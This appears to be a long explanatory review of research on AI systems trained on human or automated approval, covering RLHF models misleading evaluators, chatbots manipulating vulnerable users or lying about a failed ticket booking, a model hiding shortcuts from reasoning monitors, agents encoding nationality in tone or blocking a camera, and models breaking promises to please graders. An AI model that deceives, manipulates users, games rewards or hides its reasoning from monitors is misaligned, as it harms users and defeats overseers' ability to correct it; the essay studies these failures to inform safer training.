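The behaviour that looks best to evaluators has a higher apparent value than the behaviour that is best, but a lower true value. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best behaviour. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited, that evaluators' choices follow the usual comparison formula, that they always see the same thing when the agent behaves the same way, and that they do not know the agent's habits. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved could not be misled in this way, which is a reason to prefer observers who have watched an agent for a long time.

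People may not have time to check an AI's work even when none of it is hidden. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs that each model produced before and after this training, with a bonus for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could test it.

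| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

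The outputs were barely more correct than before. In the second row, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a person tried. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain the results.

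This is strong evidence that approval can rise without the work improving, at least for small models and hurried evaluators. The programming result is less direct evidence, because the reward came from an automatic test meant to imitate how people check programs.

If evaluators approve of bad work because they can't see the problem, the obvious solution is to give them better information. The depth lines were a simple way to do this for the robot hand. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But rewarding correctness requires someone to already know the right answers, and approval is most useful as a reward when nobody does.

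Another option is to leave the evaluators' view as it is and correct for what they couldn't see. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The agent learned the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. They also knew exactly what their simulated evaluators believed, which nobody would know about real people. More feedback would not have helped in the fourth case, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The evaluator's choices therefore can't show how much they would mind the errors being discarded.

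Software that looks for deception may not help evaluators much either. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs and could detect the flaws almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the method did little better than guessing.

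### Competing for an audience

Sellers and politicians benefit directly from the approval of people who can't check their claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who each chose between two competing messages. Each model then learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

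A separate language model compared each message with the original product description, biography or news article and looked for false claims. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
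| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, one pitch for a watch case called it silicone, a material the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing raised the stated death toll from 78 to 80.

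The tradeoff looks starker in El and Zou's abstract than in their table. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is correct for Qwen but means that about three more messages in every hundred contained disinformation. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain from one training run with a rise in deception from another. For example, the Llama run that improved sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, but the abstract lists that gain beside a 14.0% rise.

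False claims rose in five of the six rows, though mostly by small amounts. In Llama's social media posts, false claims fell while approval rose, so approval and deception do not always increase together.

El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). False claims had risen by only 0.3 percentage points in those pitches, so most of the preference must have come from something else, such as better writing. This makes the problem harder to notice, because a company would see better pitches with a few more lies among them.

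### Working on the observer

An agent can also win approval by exploiting the observer's existing state of mind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users played by language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good feedback when the chatbot gave sensible advice, but a susceptible minority gave it when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Each conversation came with background information about the user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

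Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to recognise susceptible users from details other than the word "gullible".

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Susceptible users rate encouragement 1 and sensible advice 0, while the others rate them −1 and 1. A chatbot averages 0.98 if it advises everyone sensibly and −0.96 if it encourages everyone, but it can average 1.00 if it can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, maximising average approval would protect the susceptible minority, but personalisation removes that protection. Average approval rises by only 0.02, so a developer who monitors the average would hardly notice the change.

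Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. These tests do not include conversations with the kind of user who triggers the harmful behaviour.

In another scenario, the chatbot did influence the observer. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot's next answers more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

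All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. The experiments don't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. They do show that, under ordinary training, a chatbot learns to single out such people if they exist and it can recognise them. The models had already received safety training, but their behaviour still changed within a few rounds of feedback.

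### Delaying the judgment and mixing in other rewards

Asking users for approval later should help when they will find out the truth anyway. In a third scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, got an error that the user couldn't see, and learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The user will probably be pleased if asked to rate the chat immediately, but not after arriving at the airport without a ticket. Williams and colleagues list short-sighted feedback among the reasons people are exploitable, but did not test a longer delay.

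The case for delay is weaker when the harm is slow or the observer changes. The simulated smokers gave their ratings after they had felt the pleasure of smoking but before they became ill. The people who talked to an affirming chatbot for three weeks felt increasingly well understood by it. Hibbard's later target of lifelong satisfaction had the same weakness.

A long delay also requires the agent to connect approval with something it did much earlier. If it learns to plan for that approval, it has more time and more ways to influence the person. Williams and colleagues trained some chatbots over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. MONA is meant to avoid this problem by pairing a short-sighted agent with far-sighted approval.

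Developers can also combine approval with rewards for other things, so that one signal corrects the faults of another. Whether this works depends on how the signals are weighted, as the GPT-4o update showed, and on whether the other signal covers the situations in which approval goes wrong. Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario. But the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, so adding the examples mainly made the problem harder to detect.

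Filtering worked somewhat better. A second language model removed conversations it classified as harmful, so that the chatbot would not learn from a thumbs-up for bad advice. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In some scenarios, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

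In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket. The chatbot learned instead to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Like lying, this avoided the bad rating it would get for admitting the error, and the filter usually missed this tactic.

### When disapproval teaches concealment

Disapproval, like a filter, can act only on misconduct that somebody notices. In the formula for faking, a larger penalty c makes faking less attractive but concealment more valuable. Raising the chance of fooling the observer by 10 percentage points is worth 0.1 × (1 + c), which is 0.2 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 4. If a larger penalty still doesn't stop the faking, it gives the agent a stronger reason to hide it well.

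Something similar happened in a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

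If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The reasoning would have looked much cleaner to anyone searching it for suspicious words, although the model's behaviour had become worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. No human observer was involved, so this is evidence about how a penalty affects a learner, not about how people express disapproval.

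People could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the corridor robot drops a parcel and reports it, and the person frowns. The frown discourages both the drop and the report, and it is much easier for the robot to stop reporting than to stop dropping parcels. To avoid this, the person would have to react to the report separately, and perhaps thank the robot for it. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful for detecting shortcuts, but the company needs other ways to discourage them.

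### Limiting how far training can go

All these problems get worse as an agent gets better at maximising its signal, so developers often limit how far training can change a model. The usual method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average approval − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

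new probability ∝ original probability × e^(approval / β)

The penalty keeps a rare fault rare only if it is strong enough. Suppose the original model gives a deceptive answer 1% of the time and an honest one otherwise, and the deceptive answer earns 1 point more approval. Training raises the deceptive answer's share to 2.7% when β, the strength of the penalty, is 1, to 60% when β is 0.2, and to 99.6% when β is 0.1.

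However, the formula limits honest improvements just as much. A better answer that the original model gives 1% of the time and earns 1 point more approval would also rise to only 2.7% with β at 1. El and Zou cite research by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that in practice the penalty reduced misbehaviour but also made models perform worse.

A KL penalty can also make misbehaviour harder to see. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks with exploitable rewards. With the penalty, the models still learned to exploit the reward, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This is possibly because the original models usually wrote about solving problems honestly, so the penalty discouraged changes to the reasoning even when the solution had changed. Models trained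 without the penalty misbehaved more on other tests, so removing it would not have been a clear improvement.

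## Seeking approval versus doing what would be approved of

Agents trained on approval can behave well for different reasons. One might be an approval seeker, which wants future approval and does whatever will bring the most of it. Another might be an approval-directed agent, which picks the action that its overseer (the person who judges it) would rate highest now, without planning to obtain approval later. A third might value the approved conduct itself, and would be honest, for example, even if nobody approved of its honesty.

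On an ordinary delivery, all of these agents do the same thing. They differ when a plan to deceive the overseer is certain to succeed. Suppose the corridor robot drops a parcel and breaks the cup inside. It can admit this, or it can report that the cup was already broken when it collected the parcel. No camera recorded the fall, and nobody will ever find out. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

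| Plan | How the overseer will react | How the overseer would rate the plan now, knowing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the fall | −1 | +2 |
| Blame the sender | +1 | −8 |

The approval seeker blames the sender because it cares about the middle column, while the approval-directed agent admits the fall because it cares about the last column. An agent that values honesty admits the fall regardless of either column. The example assumes the lie is certain to succeed, because an approval seeker that feared discovery might also tell the truth.

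When the overseer wants the agent to be dishonest, for example by lying to a customer, the approval-directed agent does so and the honest agent refuses. The honest agent is therefore safer with a bad overseer. But if training has given the honest agent a slightly wrong idea of honesty, a good overseer may find it harder to correct than the approval-directed agent.

An agent can be short-sighted without being approval-directed. A TAMER agent uses a discount factor of 0, but it still predicts the reaction it is about to get. If the overseer believes the lie and approves, the agent learns to lie. The ratings in the last column, by contrast, come from someone who knows the report is false.

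### Letting today's overseer judge the plan

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments with pairs of clips, developed the idea of approval-directed agents in the 2010s. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) explains the idea's appeal with a parallel that Abram Demski drew in 2018.

Demski started with agents that have a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. An agent that wants the formula to output a high number can simply rewrite the formula, which researchers call wireheading. The remedy is to score every plan with the formula the agent has now:

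wireheading agent: choose the plan with the highest U_later(outcome)

observation-utility agent: choose the plan with the highest U_now(outcome)

Suppose U counts delivered parcels. One plan delivers five parcels, and another delivers none but rewrites U to always output a million. The wireheading agent compares 5 with 1,000,000 and rewrites U. The observation-utility agent compares 5 with 0 and delivers the parcels. Demski credits this solution to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who credited Nick Hay.

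Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, a person's evaluation replaces the formula, and the agent can raise its score by deceiving or manipulating the person. An approval-directed agent applies the same remedy, with the overseer's judgment in place of U. It rejects a plan to brainwash the overseer because today's overseer would disapprove of the plan, even though the overseer would approve once brainwashed.

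The parallel between an overseer's ratings and a utility function is attractive because nobody has to list the forms of manipulation in advance. Any trick the overseer would object to gets a low rating, even if nobody has thought of it yet. But a utility function is part of the agent and can score millions of plans, while the overseer is a separate person who can't rate that many.

### When the stand-in errs or the overseer cannot follow

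A person considers several plans a second, which adds up to millions a year. Byrnes expects useful AI systems to need billions or trillions of evaluations, and expects that people could not read the plans anyway, because they would be written in terms of the AI's own world model, which people could not understand. The agent therefore needs a learned predictor of the overseer's ratings.

The stand-in will make mistakes, and an agent that searches for high ratings will tend to find them. Suppose an agent considers a billion plans, of which 1,000 deserve the top rating. If the stand-in gives the top rating to all of these and to one in a million of the bad plans, about 1,000 bad plans get it too, and half of the top-rated plans are bad. In the case of the broken cup, a stand-in that had learned from reactions to past reports would have learned from nods at successful lies as well, and nothing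 in those reactions would lead it to rate the new lie at −8.

Christiano was more optimistic about such errors. In *Act based agents*, an essay on Arbital, he argues that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An agent with a roughly correct idea of what its user wants will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which gives the user a chance to correct its remaining mistakes. He compares the good-enough interpretations to a massive crater that contains the correct one, and says they all eventually lead to the same place.

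This argument works well if the stand-in's errors are small and scattered, but less well if the agent searches hard for plans that the stand-in overrates, because a single large error might be enough to cause a bad outcome. Christiano acknowledged that a mistake in the underlying framework could also cause one, and thought that more likely than a badly wrong model of what people want.

The other difficulty is that the overseer may not understand the plan. An agent designing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to sound like something no human overseer could evaluate. If people only judged results, they could wait to see whether the device worked. An approval-directed agent needs a rating before it acts, so its overseer's ignorance limits what it can do.

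A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated overseer can understand. This would help with ideas that can be broken down into familiar ones. But it would also reward explanations that merely sound convincing, and language models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers.

Christiano accepted that his agents have only as much foresight as their users, and thought this helped make them safe. He thought users could evaluate the AI's decisions if their abilities were close enough to its own, even if they needed several days to evaluate a decision it made in seconds. Users could also get help from other AI systems of the same kind, or delegate the judging to people they trust. He intended this arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

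His longer-term research programme, iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" in Byrnes's title), aimed to make overseers more capable by repeatedly giving them AI assistance and training new systems to imitate the assisted overseers. Byrnes does not think this would work well, but wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents.

It is also unclear what the overseer should approve. Christiano gives the example of a machine choosing a chess move. Its user might have a preference about the move itself, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, about the respect a win would bring the research team, or about living a fulfilling life. Approving single moves keeps the agent under close control but requires the user to play chess well. The user needs almost no chess skill to approve whatever leads to a fulfilling life, but the agent then has to work out most of the plan.

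### Rewarding plans instead of results

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turned part of this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Like TAMER, MONA trains the agent only on the reward for the current step:

reward = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that looked promising to the overseer at the time.

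Suppose the corridor robot could switch off a camera and then lie about a broken cup. In ordinary training, approval for the successful lie also reinforces switching off the camera. In MONA, the reward for switching off the camera depends only on the overseer's judgment of that action. The researchers proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. A MONA agent still gains by making the overseer overrate its current action.

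The MONA paper tested its method in three small environments, each with a shortcut that took more than one step. Within each environment, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they were trained to optimize.

In a programming task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

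Both agents tried the shortcut during training, but only the ordinary one learned to use it. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They suspect the instruction affected the learning in subtle ways.

In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

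The ordinary agent made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described the applicant as Welsh, the agent wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When only the nationality was changed to English, it wrote of very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped nationalities across the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not change its performance.

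The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. Each step took 0.01 points off the score, so blocking the camera raised the total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

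The overseer's approval in this grid came from a formula based on the desired behaviour, so the researchers could add errors to it. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. But even with large errors, there was a planning distance long enough for the agent to deliver a box and too short for it to learn to block the camera. In a real task, a designer would have to find that distance without knowing what the shortcut was.

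An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to discover excellent strategies that make no sense to the overseer. The researchers mention a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

MONA also doesn't prevent shortcuts that take only one step. The programming agent could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter its user and earn approval for that same message. A robot trained with MONA could likewise learn to blame the sender for the broken cup if the overseer believed its report. The researchers recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, and using other methods to catch misconduct within a step.

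Using results to improve the overseer's judgment defeats the purpose of approval. In the loan task, the researchers also scored each summary by whether a fixed model made the correct loan decision after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the fixed model decide correctly. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. This conflicts with the advice to ask users for their approval later, when they know more. Users who judge later can catch a flattering answer that turned out to be wrong, but their approval also rewards the agent for arranging a result that only looks good.

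MONA controls which behaviour gets reinforced, but this does not determine what the agent comes to want. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a strong character of its own might pursue shortcuts that its training never rewarded.

### When the approval stops

An agent that values approved conduct for its own sake should continue it when nobody is there to approve. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) tested this with simulated agents and a simulated caregiver. The agent had 20 steps to reach a green square on a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. The caregiver gave it 0.4 points each time it reached the green square, and it lost 0.045 points for each step forward. The caregiver left halfway through training, after 6,000 attempts.

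After the caregiver left, a standard reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square. This is expected, because only the penalty for moving remained, so the best policy was to stay put. The result depends on the agent still learning at that point, since an agent with a fixed policy would have kept going to the green square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent an internal social reward model, a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. When the caregiver was absent, the agent received the predicted reward instead:

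total reward = task reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this model, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped agents learn in new surroundings. Some agents trained with the caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then continued learning alone on grids with five. They did better there than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05), and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Rewards may be easier to transfer to a new grid than policies, because the network only has to recognise that a step reaches the green square, while a policy has to get the whole route right.

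In another version, a second agent could reach its goal only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached its goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with an internal reward continued to help. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people feel when they act altruistically.

Internalization failed when the network had too little experience. With one twelfth of the training data, the agent collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. It was walking in loops to exploit inconsistencies in the network's predictions of the caregiver's judgment, and the caregiver was no longer there to disapprove.

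Real approval is harder to internalize than the approval in these experiments, which used tiny worlds and a caregiver who wanted one simple thing and never misjudged whether it had happened. If the caregiver had praised the agent for moving the boulder, as people might naturally do, the agent could have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. The network also learns only from the reactions it received. If a child's lies had always fooled its parents, a network like this would learn that the parents approve of what the child did. The internal observer can discourage the lie about the broken cup only if it knows more than the parents did.

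### Pride and imagined observers

According to Byrnes, people carry this kind of well-informed observer around with them. His hypothesis, set out in posts from 2025 and developed further in 2026, is that the human brain has an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes the good opinion of others feel rewarding, even when those others are only imagined. People who think of themselves as honest feel a small burst of pleasure, which they experience as pride.

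Byrnes illustrates this with a man called Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would later be impressed. But the Hugh Alex imagines already knows about the trick and is appalled, so the plan feels bad as soon as Alex thinks of it. The imagined Hugh has the same role as the overseer in Demski's solution to the hard problem.

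The imagined person need not be present, or even real. Byrnes mentions Jesus and cartoon characters, and notes that Hugh's actual opinion of honesty matters less than what Alex thinks it is. He thinks some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. This would explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. But the drive is one consideration among several, and Alex might still deceive Hugh if he had strong enough reasons.

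Byrnes supports the hypothesis mainly with everyday examples and a sketch of how the brain might implement it. The examples show that people are sometimes honest in private, but not that an inborn drive is responsible. One commenter suggested that the drive might instead be a proxy for long-term cooperation, since Hugh would become an enemy if he discovered the trick. A lie that is certain to succeed should distinguish between the two explanations, because Alex would have nothing to fear. But people can rarely be certain, and someone who has learned to be careful may stay careful even when they don't need to be.

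People also combine the three types. Alex wants Hugh's real approval, judges his own plans as Hugh would, and may have come to value honesty for itself. Byrnes applies Approval Reward to status-seeking as well as to norm enforcement, so a machine built with a similar drive might acquire both.

### Whether pride would restrain a powerful machine

The case for optimism is that humans have high general intelligence and also judge plans by imagining how an observer would see them. If the brain can do this, engineers might be able to build something similar into an AI, with the AI in Alex's place and its human supervisor in Hugh's. Byrnes argues that at least some people make the world better, and a designer could model the AI on them rather than on the average person.

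Asking what an imagined observer would approve of also works better than seeking actual approval when nobody else understands a plan. Jesus could not have evaluated a paper on string theory, but a physicist who admires him might still refuse to fake a result in one. Likewise, a supervisor who knows nothing about plasma physics can disapprove of lying about it. This works for misconduct that the observer can recognise without technical knowledge, but it does not help if the technology itself is dangerous and the machine has been honest about it.

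One reason for pessimism is that people who presumably have this drive are building AI systems that Byrnes considers misaligned. He also expects technological progress to go badly for humanity even without them. If pride partly reflects a need for other people's cooperation, it may also be a poor guide to how a machine that needs nobody would behave. The same commenter suggested that copies of an AI might come to want each other's approval instead of people's. Byrnes says he does not know whether this approach leads to safe AI.

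Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about philosophy, made a more specific objection in the comments, which was that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. A real Hugh can notice that Alex has misunderstood him and say so, but an imagined Hugh only comes to match Alex's beliefs more closely. The undertrained network in the experiment by Rong and Kleiman-Weiner is a small example, since the agent went round in circles while fully approving of its own actions.

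Dai also doubted that imagined approval motivates much difficult work. He could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the approval of fictional or historical characters, and thought people in those fields mostly wanted the approval of living people. He added that people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and that if someone built a safe AI by limiting its intelligence, somebody else would copy the design and remove the limit.

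Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan. He needs only some people to act this way sometimes, so that he can study how the brain does it. He pointed out that the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building an aeroplane that looked like a bird.

This is a fair answer to the question of how common such motives are, but it doesn't solve the problem of correction. The obvious solution is to keep updating the imagined overseer with the real one's reactions, but this would let the agent change how its future plans are judged by influencing the real overseer. Hibbard's detector, which kept learning from people, had the same weakness. An agent that judged such a plan with its current imagined overseer would reject it if that overseer was already accurate enough to recognise the manipulation. The imagined overseer therefore needs to be good at the start, but not perfect, which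 is similar to what Christiano argued with his crater analogy.

### Whose side trained models take

Researchers have begun to test whether training leads language models to do what their users or developers want, or what the models predict will get a good score. They mostly study automated graders, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, rather than human observers, but the question is similar for both.

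*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. For example, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Reward-seeking can't be detected while the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended. Telling the model in its instructions that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

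The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what a grader rewards and what some other authority prefers. The documents never described how AI models respond.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the other authority wanted the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse.
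3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each chose a given option.

Both copies learned about two opposing authorities because a model that hears only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. In early experiments, models did reason in this way. The main measure compares how often the two copies chose the option:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the other authority wants it)

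where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes changes comparable when an option is already very common or very rare.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

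They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in logits |
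|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it more dishonest. Its rate of promise-breaking fell to 9% only when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The grader's preference should have mattered much less to an agent that valued honesty in itself.

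The result does not distinguish an approval seeker from an approval-directed agent that has adopted the grader as its overseer, because both would break the promise if the grader favoured doing so. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test the model in a situation where it could fool the grader with a lie and knew that the grader would object if it understood. The researchers also did not try to distinguish models that want a good score for its own sake from those that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to their goals.

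The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. Their preferences among the other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents biased the models towards the grader.

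Training a model to cheat on tests had an even larger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 86 points for a version of it trained to cheat.

Not every model trained in this way sides with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The amount or content of the training could explain the difference.

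Newer models also show signs of taking their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adapted their answers to fit. Software that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

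### Why varied training could favour the approval seeker

A model does not need any concept of reward to earn a lot of it. In the extreme case, it could memorise the right action for every training task. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores with a simple mathematical model when training would instead favour a model that thinks about its grader. *Physics of RL* starts from something like the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads:

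rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × (reward with the trait − reward without it)

Here p is how often the model reasons about what the grader wants. If this reasoning raises the reward by 0.1, p grows at a rate of about 0.001 when p is 1%, but 0.025 when p is 50%. If the reasoning starts out rare, it can therefore stay rare if the model first learns to do the task well without it.

When a model trains on more kinds of task, what it learns in one can carry over to others. Suppose practice at guessing what graders want has 5% of its original effect on every other task, while practice at a task-specific skill has 1%. With one task, neither has an advantage. With 100 tasks, each skill benefits from practice on its own task and on the 99 others, so guessing what graders want improves 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as fast as with one task, and the task-specific skill improves 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times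 as fast.

In the post's simulations, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely if it gave an initial advantage and carried over to other tasks at least as well as task-specific skills. Even a very rare tendency to think about the grader could become dominant if the training was varied enough. These are assumptions that nobody had tested on a real model at that point. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that skill at the task helps a model that thinks about its grader, and a commenter pointed out that it omits how hard each skill is to learn.

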